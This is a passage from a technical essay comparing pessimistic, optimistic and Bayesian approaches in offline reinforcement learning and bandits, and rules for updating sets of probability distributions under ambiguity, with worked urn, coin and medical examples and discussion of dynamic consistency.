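The optimist's regret is at most $2b_{\text{chosen}}$. The best arm's true mean is at most its upper bound, which is no higher than the chosen arm's upper bound, and the chosen arm's upper bound is at most $2b_{\text{chosen}}$ above its true mean. The pessimist's regret is at most $2b_{\text{best}}$. The chosen arm's true mean is at least its lower bound, which is no lower than the best arm's lower bound, and the best arm's lower bound is at most $2b_{\text{best}}$ below its true mean. *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*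 (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes the pessimist's inequality as folklore and points out that the regret bounds for optimism use the same reasoning.

In the online setting, each pull of the chosen arm shrinks $b_{\text{chosen}}$, which automatically tightens the optimist's limit, but the pessimist's limit depends on the best arm, which the pessimist may never pull.

### Why pessimism guards against overvalued actions

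In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed set of records and must choose a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each situation. It cannot collect new data to correct a mistake. In the two-arm example, the optimist's limit therefore stays at 1.0, the whole range of possible rewards. The pessimist's limit is 0.2 if A is the best arm and 1.0 if B is.

The danger grows with the number of options. Suppose A's record is as before and there are 20 other arms, each with four pulls and a true 30% chance of returning 1 rather than 0. The chance that at least one of them has returned 1 on three or four of its pulls is about 83%, and in that case the greedy rule picks a bad arm over A. With $\alpha=-1$, a bad arm beats A only if it has returned 1 on all four pulls, and the chance that any of the 20 has done so is about 15%. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, made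 worse by uneven data.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a bound that shows why overestimates do more harm than underestimates. Let $f(x)$ be the true value of option $x$ and $\hat f(x)$ its estimated value. If $x^*$ is the best option and $\hat x$ the one with the highest estimate, then

$$f(x^*)-f(\hat x)\ \le\ \min_x\{f(x^*)-\hat f(x)\}+\max_x\{\hat f(x)-f(x)\}.$$

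The first term is small if at least one good option is estimated fairly accurately. The second is small only if no option is greatly overestimated. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks have many bad policies, few good ones and too little data to assess most of them, so a greedy learner will probably choose a bad policy with an inflated estimate. A penalty for uncertainty reduces the overestimates but also lowers the estimates of good policies. They find that the best amount of pessimism is generally between none and the maximum, so pessimism seems more like a setting to tune than a principle to follow.

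### Pessimistic value iteration

In most offline problems an action also affects which situation comes next. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend the pessimistic rule to tasks with $H$ steps, where each step pays between 0 and 1. Their algorithm works backwards:

1. Begin at the last step and set the value of everything after it to zero.
2. For each situation and action, use the records to estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the situation that follows.
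3. Subtract a penalty $\Gamma_h(s,a)$ that is large enough to exceed the estimation error with high probability. Raise any negative result to zero, and cap the result at the most that the remaining steps could pay.
4. In each situation, choose the action with the highest score, record that score as the situation's value, and move back one step.

The penalty can be the same function that online algorithms add as a bonus, and Jin and colleagues say that their method "simply flips the sign". If the penalties do exceed the errors, the shortfall from the best policy $\pi^*$ is at most

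$$2\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[\Gamma_h(s_h,a_h)\big].$$

The average runs over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet, so gaps in the records elsewhere don't weaken the guarantee.

Suppose the learner first chooses between two rooms, which earns no reward, and then pulls the only arm in that room, A or B. The records contain 100 visits to room A and 4 to room B, and the penalty for $n$ visits is $1/\sqrt n$. At the second step, the rooms are worth 0.40 and 0.10 after the penalty. At the first step, the algorithm subtracts the penalty again, which leaves 0.30 for room A and $-0.40$, raised to zero, for room B, so it chooses room A. If room A is the better choice, the shortfall is at most $2\times(0.1+0.1)=0.4$. If room B is better, the formula gives a limit of $2\times(0.5+0.5)=2$, which is uninformative because the learner could never lose that much.

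Jin and colleagues also prove that when rewards and transitions depend linearly on known features, no algorithm can improve on their guarantee in the worst case, except by factors that depend mainly on the numbers of features and steps. They conclude that pessimism is minimax optimal.

### Worst-case regret does not favour pessimism

That conclusion seems to settle the matter for offline learning, but by the usual standard optimism is just as good. Xiao and colleagues study a learner that sees a fixed number of pulls for each of $k$ arms and then picks one arm for good. Its regret is the best arm's mean minus the expected mean of the arm it picks. They prove that every algorithm has a regret of at least some constant times $1/\sqrt{n_{\min}}$ on some problem, where $n_{\min}$ is the number of pulls of the least-sampled arm. They then prove that an index rule never has a regret above

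$$12\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k/\delta)}{n_{\min}}}$$

for any $\alpha$ between $-\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$ and $+\sqrt{2\ln(k/\delta)}$. Here $\delta$ is a number that depends only on $k$ and $n_{\min}$. The two limits differ by no more than a constant and a logarithmic factor, so to that accuracy every rule in the range is minimax optimal, whether it is optimistic, greedy or pessimistic. Even someone who judges algorithms by their worst case therefore has no reason, on this standard, to make the algorithm itself pessimistic.

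Arms A and B show why. A pessimistic learner picks A and an optimistic one picks B, and either could be picking the worse arm. Four pulls can't settle which arm is better, and the possible losses are similar in size.

The rules perform very differently on particular problems. Pessimism does well if the data thoroughly cover at least one good arm. Optimism does well if there is a good arm and the data thoroughly cover every arm worse than it. The condition for pessimism is usually easier to meet. Suppose a random five of ten arms have ample data and the rest have one pull each. The chance that pessimism has the better guarantee is then at least $1-1/252$, or more than 99%. With two arms, one of them well sampled, the corresponding figure is 50%. In simulations by Xiao and colleagues, the share of problems on which pessimism did best also approached 100% as the number of arms grew. Someone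 who always follows Savage's axioms could use this argument, because it relies on how often each rule does better rather than on the worst case. The argument would mislead a hospital whose doctors had thoroughly tested only the bad treatments.

Xiao and colleagues prove that no offline algorithm can do nearly as well on every problem as the best algorithm for that problem, although online algorithms can in the long run. Their proof compares two mirror-image problems, with arm 1 better in the first and arm 2 better in the second. A rule that leans towards arm 1 has far less regret than an even-handed rule in the first problem, as does a rule that leans towards arm 2 in the second. No algorithm can match each rule on the problem it favours, and the gap grows without limit as data accumulate, even though both leaning rules remain minimax optimal up to a constant.

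Pessimism comes out ahead only when they divide the regret on each problem by the problem's difficulty, defined as the error that remains when someone knows which arm is best and has to estimate its mean. For pessimism, this ratio never exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\ln n}$, where $n$ is the total number of pulls. For the optimistic and greedy rules, it grows faster than that on some sequences of data sets. Under this weighting, a rule must have low regret when the data cover the best arm well, but may have high regret when they don't. The weighting also reconciles the result with that of Jin and colleagues, whose lower bound divides the regret by the uncertainty along the best policy's path.

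Whether this weighting is reasonable depends on who produced the data. If experienced doctors chose the treatments in the records, the best treatment is probably among those they used often, so a rule that does well in that case is sensible. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a user who accepts Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms must choose pessimistically. They looked instead for a justification based on regret, which makes their case for pessimism instrumental.

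### A learner that changes its attitude

Many learners start with records and then collect more data by acting. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, show how constant optimism or constant pessimism fails such learners. Suppose every treatment but one has a long record. If only one more patient will come, an optimistic learner gives that patient the untried treatment, even when several others work well. If thousands will come, a pessimistic learner may never discover a better treatment. Their algorithm moves from pessimism towards optimism as rounds accumulate, and at any point it does nearly as well as the better of the two. They compare it with both the best arm (here, the best treatment) and the logging policy, the mix of arms that produced the records.

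*Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) uses an exploration budget to switch between pessimism and optimism. The learner sets a baseline slightly below the pessimistic score of its safest arm. The budget is the sum of the pessimistic scores of all its choices, including the one it is considering, minus the baseline for each round. The learner takes the optimistic action only if doing so would leave the budget above zero. With arms A and B and a baseline of 0.38, choosing B at once would leave the budget at $0.10-0.38=-0.28$, so the learner pulls A. If the scores stayed the same, each pull of A would add 0.02 to the budget, and the learner could first try B in round 16.

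The choice between optimism and pessimism depends on whether the learner controls its data, not on how many decisions it makes. In *Online Learning with Off-Policy Feedback*, Gabbianelli, Papini and Neu (2022) study a learner that acts in every round but sees only the reward of the action that another, fixed policy takes. The learner therefore finds out nothing about an action by choosing it. They use the exponential-weights algorithm with reward estimates that are deliberately a little low, especially for actions the other policy seldom takes. Suppose that policy takes the best action half the time and some other action once in 1,000 rounds. With a suitable learning rate, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret bound over $T$ rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{2T}$. Standard analysis of the same algorithm without this pessimism gives $\sqrt{1000T}$.

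These results support the view that the attitude is a tool. The learner with the budget has the same objective in round 16 as in round 15, a high total reward, and it tries B because it can now collect more data. Someone who simply disliked unknown odds would not have that reason to change.

But the argument explains optimism better than pessimism. People who maximise expected utility also explore more when many rounds remain, because they can use what they learn in later rounds. In the last round new information is worthless, so they choose the arm with the highest expected reward. Losing feedback therefore explains why a bonus for unfamiliar arms should disappear, but not why a penalty should replace it.

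Prior beliefs can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose the learner's prior is worth 20 earlier pulls of each arm with an average reward of 0.30. Its expected reward is then 0.47 for A and 0.35 for B, so it chooses A. This prior also protects the learner from the 20 bad arms, since even four payments out of four would raise an arm's expected reward only to 0.42. With a weaker prior, worth two pulls of each arm with an average reward of 0.50, the expected rewards are 0.50 for A and 0.57 for B, and the learner chooses B even if it can make only one pull. A learner can therefore choose A because it believes that unfamiliar arms tend to be bad, without being averse to ambiguity.

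### Averaging instead of assuming the worst

A learner that has a posterior, meaning its beliefs after seeing the data, can average over it and drop the penalty. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, do this with a method called NEUBAY, whose objective they describe as ambiguity-neutral. They train 100 neural networks on the records to simulate the environment. The networks tend to disagree where data are scarce, so together they serve as a rough posterior $\mathbb{P}$. If $J(\pi,m)$ is the reward of policy $\pi$ in simulator $m$ and $\mathcal M$ is the set of plausible simulators, the conservative objective (a robust Markov decision process) and the neutral one are

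$$\max_\pi\min_{m\in\mathcal M}J(\pi,m)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\max_\pi\mathbb{E}_{m\sim\mathbb P}\,[J(\pi,m)].$$

The first comparison of the two approaches uses a bandit with two arms. The records cover only one arm, which pays half the time, and the estimated uncertainty about the unseen arm is about ten times that of the familiar one. With a big enough penalty for uncertainty, the learner pulls the familiar arm in all 100 rounds. The Bayesian learner briefly tries the unseen arm and then commits to whichever seems better. If ten trials were enough to tell, it would lose 2 in total, compared with always pulling the familiar arm, when the unseen arm pays 30% of the time, and gain 20 when it pays 70% of the time.

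Much of this advantage comes from feedback. The Bayesian learner trains offline, but when it acts, it adjusts its choices to the rewards it has received so far. With only one pull, it would have no earlier rewards to adjust to. The bandit example is therefore better evidence about the value of collecting data than about what to do when no more data will come.

NEUBAY set new best average scores on 7 of 33 standard datasets for robot control, and 3 of these improvements were statistically significant. Conservative methods still did better on average in all four groups of tasks.

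| Group of tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit (handling objects) | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze (finding a way through a maze) | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 11 datasets from poor policies and 5 of 7 from fairly good policies with moderately varied behaviour, but on only 3 of 15 from fairly good policies that had tried few alternatives. The theory suggests much the same pattern, because pessimism has a strong guarantee when the data cover good behaviour and almost none otherwise.

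Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY itself, which tests pessimism more fairly because the rest of the method stays the same. On D4RL locomotion, the average score was 80.1 without a penalty, 80.4 with a moderate one and 57.4 with the heaviest. On one dataset, a penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. On AntMaze, however, every penalty greatly reduced performance, so the conservative methods' lead there probably comes partly from other features of their design. The test somewhat favours neutrality because Ni and colleagues kept settings they had tuned for the version without a penalty.

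### What reason for pessimism remains

The reply to pessimism is right when a user trusts the posterior and wants only a high average reward. The neutral objective then gives the best policy according to the user's own beliefs, and a penalty can only lower the expected reward. Pessimism therefore needs a further reason, and several such reasons don't involve a dislike of unknown odds.

The posterior may be unreliable. NEUBAY has no penalty, but it stops a simulation when the networks disagree too much. When Ni and colleagues made it stop much earlier, it relied more on estimates of future value, which became far too high, and the scores fell almost to zero on 16 datasets. An engineer who knows that a method tends to overvalue unfamiliar actions can subtract a penalty to correct the error. The user may also have promised not to do worse than current practice, which is why Sentenac and colleagues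 measure regret against the logging policy. Ni and colleagues suggest bringing penalties back where safety matters, which is consistent with expected utility if an accident is bad enough.

The size of the penalty is harder to justify. Ni and colleagues followed common practice and tuned their method by running it in the real environment, which an offline user can't do. The hospital's records can't show how well a treatment works if its doctors never gave it. If the hospital believes they avoided it for good medical reasons, it can use a penalty to represent that belief. If it has no such belief, trusts its posterior and still penalizes the treatment only because the odds are unknown, it is acting on ambiguity aversion.

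## Choose how a set of distributions is updated on new evidence

When a patient's test result arrives, a hospital that rates treatments by their worst case over a set of probability distributions must decide which distributions to keep and condition those on the result by Bayes' rule. A hospital with a single distribution only has to condition it. Two hospitals can start with the same set, see the same result and still choose different treatments, because they keep different distributions and so face different worst cases.

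### Three update rules

Call the set $\mathcal P$ and the evidence $E$. The common rules all condition distributions by Bayes' rule and differ in which ones they keep. One formula covers three of them:

$$\mathcal P_E=\Big\{P(\cdot\mid E):\ P\in\mathcal P,\ P(E)>0,\ P(E)\ge\alpha\max_{P'\in\mathcal P}P'(E)\Big\}.$$

Here $P(E)$ is the likelihood of a distribution, the probability it gave the evidence in advance. With $\alpha=0$, the formula describes prior-by-prior updating, which keeps every distribution that gave the evidence a positive probability. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) derives this rule from axioms about preferences. With $\alpha=1$, the formula describes maximum-likelihood updating, which keeps only the distributions with the highest likelihood. Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for that rule in 1993. *Learning Under Ambiguity* (Epstein and Schneider,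 2007) uses a likelihood threshold, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.

Suppose someone draws a ball from Ellsberg's urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow, and announces that the ball is not yellow. The bettor can now win 10 by betting on black or on red. If the urn holds $R$ red balls, the probability of this announcement was $(40+R)/120$, and the ball is black with probability $40/(40+R)$.

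| Rule | Values of R kept | Chance of black | Worst-case value of black | Worst-case value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior | 0 to 80 | 1/3 to 1 | 3.33 | 0 |
| Threshold, α = 0.8 | 56 to 80 | 1/3 to 5/12 | 3.33 | 5.83 |
| Maximum likelihood | 80 | 1/3 | 3.33 | 6.67 |

The bettor chooses black under prior-by-prior updating and red under the other two rules. The switch comes at $\alpha=1/2$.

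Both extremes have an obvious weakness. Under maximum-likelihood updating, a single ball that isn't yellow makes the bettor act as if the urn held no yellow balls. Heyen uses an example with two urns to argue that the rule has unintuitive consequences. Prior-by-prior updating ignores how well each distribution fitted the evidence. In one version of an example from Grünwald and Halpern, there are two distributions over binary variables $X$ and $Y$. The first gives $X=0$ a probability of 0.9 and the second gives it 0.1. After $X=0$, the chance that $Y=1$ is 0.9 under the first and 0.1 under the second. Anyone who sees $X=0$ has good reason to favour the first distribution, but a minimax user who updates prior by prior still guards against both and predicts $Y$ by tossing a coin.

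### Many observations

Repeated evidence makes the difference larger. Suppose each distribution in the set used by the firm that tests parts from a cheap supplier stands for one fixed defect rate. Conditioning can't change a fixed rate, so under prior-by-prior updating the firm would keep every rate it started with, however many parts it tested. It would learn only if each distribution spread its probability over several rates.

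With a likelihood threshold, the firm discards rates that fit the data badly. After $n$ tests with observed frequencies $\hat p$, the likelihood of $p$ is $e^{-nI(\hat p,p)}$ times that of the best-fitting distribution. The relative-entropy ball of radius $r$, which Van Parys and colleagues derived from a limit on disappointment, therefore contains exactly the distributions for which this ratio is at least $\alpha=e^{-rn}$. A DRO user who redraws the ball whenever data arrive is following a likelihood-threshold rule, perhaps without thinking of it as updating beliefs. With 100 tests and $r=0.03$, the threshold $\alpha$ is about 0.05. It falls towards zero as data accumulate if $r$ stays fixed, but setting $r=3/n$ keeps it at about 0.05.

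Whether the set should shrink depends on whether the source of the data stays the same. Epstein and Schneider describe a series of urns, each with five balls that are black or white. One coin toss fixes the colour of one ball in every urn. Each period, a new administrator chooses the other four, which must include at least one of each colour. A learner may work out the colour of the permanent ball from repeated draws, but learns nothing about how the next administrator will choose. If the permanent ball is black, the chance of drawing black can still be anywhere from 2/5 to 4/5. With a single unchanging urn, they expect a learner's doubts about its contents to disappear in the long run. A hospital whose mix of patients changes every year for reasons it doesn't understand is closer to the series of urns.

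### Dilation

Evidence can also make a range of probabilities wider. Dilation is the widening of a probability interval whatever the evidence turns out to be. Grünwald and Halpern (2008), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities*, recount an example by Peter Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, and the second toss may depend on the first in any way, so the two might always match or always differ. Let $c$ be the chance that they match. The second toss then comes up heads with probability

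$$\tfrac12 c+\tfrac12(1-c)=\tfrac12,$$

whatever $c$ is. If the first toss shows heads, this probability becomes $c$, and if it shows tails, it becomes $1-c$. Since $c$ can be anything from 0 to 1, either result replaces an exact probability of one half with the whole range from 0 to 1. A likelihood threshold doesn't help, because every distribution gave the first result the same probability.

In 1993 Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed that dilation requires doubt about whether the evidence makes the event more or less likely. If the lower end of the range for an event's probability falls after some piece of evidence, the distribution that produces the new lower end must give the event a smaller probability after the evidence than before, so the two are negatively related under that distribution. By the same reasoning, if the upper end rises, some distribution makes them positively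 related. A convex set that contains both distributions must also contain one under which the evidence and the event are independent. A doctor who is sure that a positive test never makes a disease less likely will therefore never see the lower end of the range for the disease fall after a positive test.

Dilation isn't a mistake in itself. Unless $c$ is exactly one half, the first toss carries information about the second, but the observer doesn't know how to interpret it. The difficulty begins when someone applies a worst-case rule to the wider range.

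### A plan that changes when the evidence arrives

The following example, adapted from Grünwald and Halpern to a medical setting, shows the difficulty. Two thirds of patients respond to a drug ($Y=1$). A new blood test returns a result $X$ of 0 or 1, and nobody knows how the result relates to the response. The set contains every joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ with $P(Y=1)=2/3$. A doctor predicts each patient's response and loses 1 for every wrong prediction.

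Before any results arrive, the best worst-case rule is to predict 1 for everyone. Its expected loss is 1/3 under every distribution in the set. No rule can guarantee less, because the test may be unrelated to the response.

Suppose that a patient's result is 0 and the doctor updates prior by prior. The chance that a patient with this result responds could then be anything from 0 to 1, so either prediction could be certain to fail. The minimax choice is to toss a fair coin, which has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the chance of a response. The same reasoning applies if the result is 1. The doctor will therefore abandon the plan whichever result comes, and can foresee this.

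The change raises the expected loss under every distribution in the set, from 1/3 for the original rule to 1/2 for tossing a coin for each patient. After either result, 0 or 1, the worst case for predicting 1 is that nobody with that result responds. This can't be true of both results if two thirds of patients respond, but a doctor who solves a new problem after each result never has to reconcile the two worst cases. Economists would say that the set is not rectangular, because it leaves out some combinations of its marginal and conditional distributions.

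With a likelihood threshold of 2/3 or more, the doctor would keep to the plan here. Under maximum-likelihood updating, for instance, the doctor keeps only distributions under which the observed result was certain, and the chance of a response stays at 2/3. But in Ellsberg's urn, the same rule makes a bettor abandon a plan. A bettor who will win nothing on yellow plans to bet on black, then switches to red after hearing that the ball isn't yellow.

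### Two games

Grünwald and Halpern explain the doctor's change of mind with two games against a bookie who wants the doctor to lose. In one, the bookie picks a distribution from the set before anyone sees $X$. In the other, the bookie picks after seeing $X$.

| Doctor's rule | Greatest expected loss if the bookie picks before seeing X | Greatest expected loss if the bookie picks after seeing X |
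|---|---|---|
| Predict 1 for everyone | 1/3 | 1 |
| Toss a coin for each patient | 1/2 | 1/2 |

If the bookie must pick a distribution before seeing $X$, the two-thirds rate limits the doctor's loss across both results together, and predicting 1 is right both before and after the doctor sees the test result. If the bookie picks after seeing $X$, the rate no longer limits the loss, because whatever the result, the bookie can choose a distribution under which no patient with that result responds. The coin toss is then right both before and after the doctor sees the result. Grünwald and Halpern prove that the minimax rule chosen in advance is an equilibrium strategy in the first game, and that the minimax rule after conditioning is one in the second. The doctor appears inconsistent only when planning for one game and then acting as if playing the other.

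The choice between the games is easy for the drug because patients' biology doesn't react to the test result, so the doctor should stick to the plan. A clerk who checks documents for forgery may be in the other game. If forgers can see which of two clerks is on duty before they decide what to submit, the share of genuine documents in last year's records doesn't limit the share that either clerk will face.

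### Two properties out of three

Dynamic consistency means that a plan judged best in advance is still judged best when its later steps come due. Siniscalchi's reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein describes a trade-off already familiar to specialists. A theory of choice can have any two of these properties in full, but not all three: freedom to represent every attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency, and consequentialism, which requires that a choice depend only on what can still happen.

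In the urn example, a bettor with Ellsberg's preferences plans to bet on black if yellow pays nothing, and on red if yellow pays 10. The bettor then learns that the ball isn't yellow, which leaves the same choice in both cases, between 10 on black and 10 on red. Under consequentialism the bettor must choose the same colour both times, but dynamic consistency requires the bettor to keep to the plan and choose black in the first case and red in the second. No value of $\alpha$ avoids this conflict, because all the rules in the formula depend only on the evidence.

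Each solution gives up something different. Epstein and Schneider allow a person to hold only rectangular sets of distributions. Siniscalchi gives up dynamic consistency and has people plan around their own later preferences, which can lead them to refuse free information. Hanany and Klibanoff give up consequentialism.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational person would be embarrassed by any of these outcomes and drop the Ellsberg preferences instead. Siniscalchi accepts embarrassment as the test but replies that some people may reflect on their preferences and keep them. A critic who still objects is then expressing a preference of their own. This is a reasonable defence of a person's tastes, but it doesn't help the doctor, who wants correct predictions and gets fewer of them under every distribution in the set.

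### Updating that protects the plan

Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, choose which distributions to keep in such a way that the original plan remains best. One of their rules keeps as many distributions as this aim allows:

1. Before the evidence arrives, find the plan with the best worst case.
2. Find the distributions in the set under which, given the evidence, the rest of the plan is at least as good as any available alternative. Consider only alternatives with the same payoffs in the states that the evidence rules out.
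3. Find the lowest value that the plan has under any of these distributions, given the evidence.
4. Keep every distribution in the original set that gives the plan at least this value, and condition it by Bayes' rule.

In the urn example, the bettor who planned to bet on red keeps only the compositions with at least 40 red balls, while the one who planned to bet on black keeps only those with at most 40.

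Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that such a person takes sunk costs into account. In their example, the bettor can first pay a sum $S$ to raise the prize on yellow from 0 to 10. The bettor then learns whether the ball is yellow and, if it isn't, bets on black or red. Paying and then betting on red guarantees an expected payoff of $20/3-S$. Not paying and then betting on black guarantees an expected payoff of $10/3$. The bettor therefore pays if $S$ is less than $10/3$.

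| | S = 3 | S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan | Pay, then bet on red | Don't pay, then bet on black |
| Guaranteed expected payoff | 3.67 | 3.33 |
| Choice left if the ball isn't yellow | 10 on black or 10 on red | 10 on black or 10 on red |
| Bet under the plan | Red | Black |
| Numbers of red balls still considered | 40 to 80 | 0 to 40 |

Once the ball turns out not to be yellow, the payment can't affect what the bettor stands to win from either colour, yet both the bet and the beliefs depend on it. Al-Najjar and Weinstein ask how anyone could justify discarding distributions after one history that they keep after another, when the evidence about the urn is the same. (The last row of the table assumes, as Hanany and Klibanoff do, that the bettor may randomise between colours. Al-Najjar and Weinstein leave randomising out. In their version the bettor with $S=3$ discards compositions with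 fewer than 20 red balls, which is just enough to become indifferent between the colours, and the bettor with $S=4$ discards none.)

They also find the method circular, because it requires people to know the best act before updating the beliefs they would normally use to choose it. Using the updated set then only leads people to carry on with the plan.

The sunk-cost example doesn't trouble Siniscalchi, because this approach is meant to allow beliefs that depend on the whole problem. He is more troubled by an example of his own, in which an urn holds 90 black, red and yellow balls, of which 30 are black and at most 30 are red. If the ball drawn isn't yellow, a bettor is told so and bets 1 on black or red. When yellow pays nothing, the best plan is to bet on black, and after hearing "not yellow" the bettor keeps every possible composition of the urn. When yellow pays 1, betting on red is also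 a best plan, but a bettor who has adopted it must discard every composition except the one with exactly 30 red balls. The bettor's doubt about the urn then disappears because of a prize on a colour that the bettor knows was not drawn. Siniscalchi considers this a serious drawback of requiring dynamic consistency, since most writers take ambiguity to depend on a person's information.

Hanany and Klibanoff prove that a person with maxmin preferences can't always carry out the plan that was best in advance unless their updated beliefs depend on the available options. Suppose an urn of 120 balls has 40 black balls and between 30 and 50 red ones, and a winning bet pays 1. A bettor who came to regard black and red as equally likely could carry out both of Ellsberg's plans. Now suppose each problem also has a third option, which pays 19/36 (about 0.53) if the ball is black or red and leaves the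 payoff on yellow unchanged. The best plans in advance are still black in one problem and red in the other. But at equal odds each bet is worth 0.50, so the bettor would abandon both plans for the new option. The bettor would keep to black only if the probability of black were at least 19/36, and to red only if it were at most 17/36.

I think the objections about belief matter less for a machine than for a person. An engineer who wants a system to keep to its plan can store the plan, without having to settle what the system now believes about the urn. The system's choice will still depend on payoffs in states that the evidence has ruled out. In the theory of infra-Bayesian agents, which also use sets of distributions, the update rule explicitly carries those payoffs forward.

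### Hill's defence

Hill (2013), in *Dynamic Consistency and Ambiguity*, argues that the trade-off rests on a poor definition of dynamic consistency, because people plan for the contingencies they expect, whereas the standard argument uses contingencies that a theorist has picked. Hill describes an investor in a drug company whose product has a one-third chance of regular performance and unknown chances of good and bad performance. Her preferences follow Ellsberg's pattern, so she prefers a position that pays if performance is good or bad to one that pays if it is regular or bad. If the company then announces only that performance was not bad, she would rather bet on regular than on good, so she seems to have reversed her preference.

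But she may also have thought that the company might announce nothing, in which case she would still want the position she first chose. Her later preferences then differ between the two contingencies, and whichever position she chooses in advance will match her preferences in one of them. Hill proves that for any list of two or more expected contingencies, some ambiguity-averse preferences satisfy both consequentialism and dynamic consistency in this sense. Conversely, he proves that if a person expects to learn only whether performance was bad, dynamic consistency requires a rectangular set, which rules out the Ellsberg preferences in this example.

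This is a good answer to critics who assume that people have a particular decision tree in mind. It helps designers less, because they usually know what their system will observe. The doctor knows that the test returns 0 or 1 and that two thirds of patients respond, but knows nothing about how the test result relates to response. The set of distributions that expresses this knowledge isn't rectangular, so by Hill's own result the doctor can't update it prior by prior and be dynamically consistent.

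### Fixed predictors and systems that re-solve

Whether any of this affects a machine-learning system depends on when the system solves its worst-case problem. A predictor with fixed weights doesn't solve one after training. Its weights define a decision rule from inputs to outputs, like the doctor's, and DRO training compares such rules by their worst expected loss before any new input arrives. In the medical example, the best rule for a network to learn is to output 1 for everyone. When the network later receives a test result of 0, it still outputs 1, because it doesn't condition the ambiguity set on that result and compute a new worst case. The conflict between a plan and a later preference therefore can't arise inside it. The same is true of a language model with fixed weights, because training has already fixed how its answers depend on what the user wrote earlier in the conversation.

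The conflict can arise when a system re-solves its worst-case problem after each observation. For instance, a controller may recompute a robust plan at every time step, or an agent may condition every simulator in a set on what it sees and pick the action with the best worst case. A diagnostic system of this kind would toss a coin for every patient and make 450 errors on average over 900 patients, compared with 300 for the fixed predictor. Both systems use the same formula and ambiguity set, so a reader who sees only the objective can't tell which behaviour to expect.

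Solving the problem again after learning the input does not change the best output if the set of distributions constrains each input separately. The robust form of direct preference optimization meets this condition, because its intervals for different pairs of answers allow every combination of values. A constraint that links inputs, such as a known overall rate or a ball around the whole joint distribution, can make the best output change once the input is known.

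Retraining on new labelled data is also a form of re-solving, but users can assess it in advance as part of the plan. Van Parys and colleagues do this when they judge a method by the forecasts it would make for every possible sample. A firm that draws the ball around the sample it gets is following a rule it has already evaluated. But their theorem concerns a decision made from one data set, so a firm that retrains every month and acts on each new model would need to evaluate the whole sequence.

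Designers who can't store a complete plan can instead use plan-protecting updates. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms for these updates that they describe as easy to implement. However, the algorithms need the original plan or the list of feasible payoffs as input. Hanany and Klibanoff (2009), in *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, extend the approach to other models of ambiguity aversion and to models based on regret.

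A designer can check whether the stored plan is worth protecting by comparing it with the re-solving system under each distribution in the set. In the medical example the plan does better under all of them, so users should keep to it whatever their attitude to ambiguity. In the sunk-cost example with $S=3$, neither choice is better under every distribution. Paying and then betting on red is worth 3.67 whatever the urn contains. Paying and then switching to black is worth anything from 0.33 to 7, and is better if the urn holds fewer than 40 red balls. A bettor who thinks the urn probably holds few red balls would do better to switch, and needs a separate reason to value the guaranteed 3.67.

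## Check whether a robust policy is consistent over time

For some sets of distributions, a system can condition every distribution on each new observation, solve its worst-case problem again, and still reach its original plan. A designer whose system has to re-solve can therefore avoid inconsistency by choosing such a set. But these sets are often larger than the designer's beliefs justify, and a larger set makes the system more cautious.

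### One coin, two tosses

Suppose a coin has a fixed probability $p$ of landing heads, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. An agent holds a bet that pays 1 if two tosses of the coin give different results, and may swap it for a sure 0.45 before or after the first toss.

Before the first toss, the bet has an expected payoff of $2p(1-p)$. This is 0.50 for a fair coin and 0.48 at either end of the range, so the worst case is 0.48 and the agent plans to keep the bet. If the first toss lands heads, the bet pays only if the second lands tails. That probability, $1-p$, could be as low as 0.40, so an agent who updates prior by prior now prefers the sure 0.45. After tails, the worst case is again 0.40 and the agent also swaps. The agent therefore always ends up with 0.45, although the bet's expected payoff was at least 0.48 for every coin the agent considered possible. The worst case is $p=0.6$ after heads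 and $p=0.4$ after tails, and no single coin has both biases.

A set is rectangular if it contains every combination of its one-step marginal and conditional distributions. Two tosses involve three one-step probabilities: heads on the first toss ($a$), heads after heads ($b$) and heads after tails ($c$). The agent's set requires $a=b=c$, so it isn't rectangular. Its rectangular hull, the smallest rectangular set that contains it, lets each of the three take any value from 0.4 to 0.6. The bet is then worth

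$$a(1-b)+(1-a)c,$$

which falls to 0.40 when $b=0.6$ and $c=0.4$, whatever $a$ is.

| | Fixed bias | Rectangular hull |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value before the first toss | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Worst-case value after either result | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Choice before the first toss | Keep the bet | Swap |
| Choice after the first toss | Swap | (already swapped) |
| Final payoff | 0.45 | 0.45 |

With the hull, the agent swaps immediately and doesn't change its mind later. But it is no better off than before, and it is consistent only because it now allows for coins whose bias changes between tosses, which its original beliefs ruled out.

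### Epstein and Schneider's theorem

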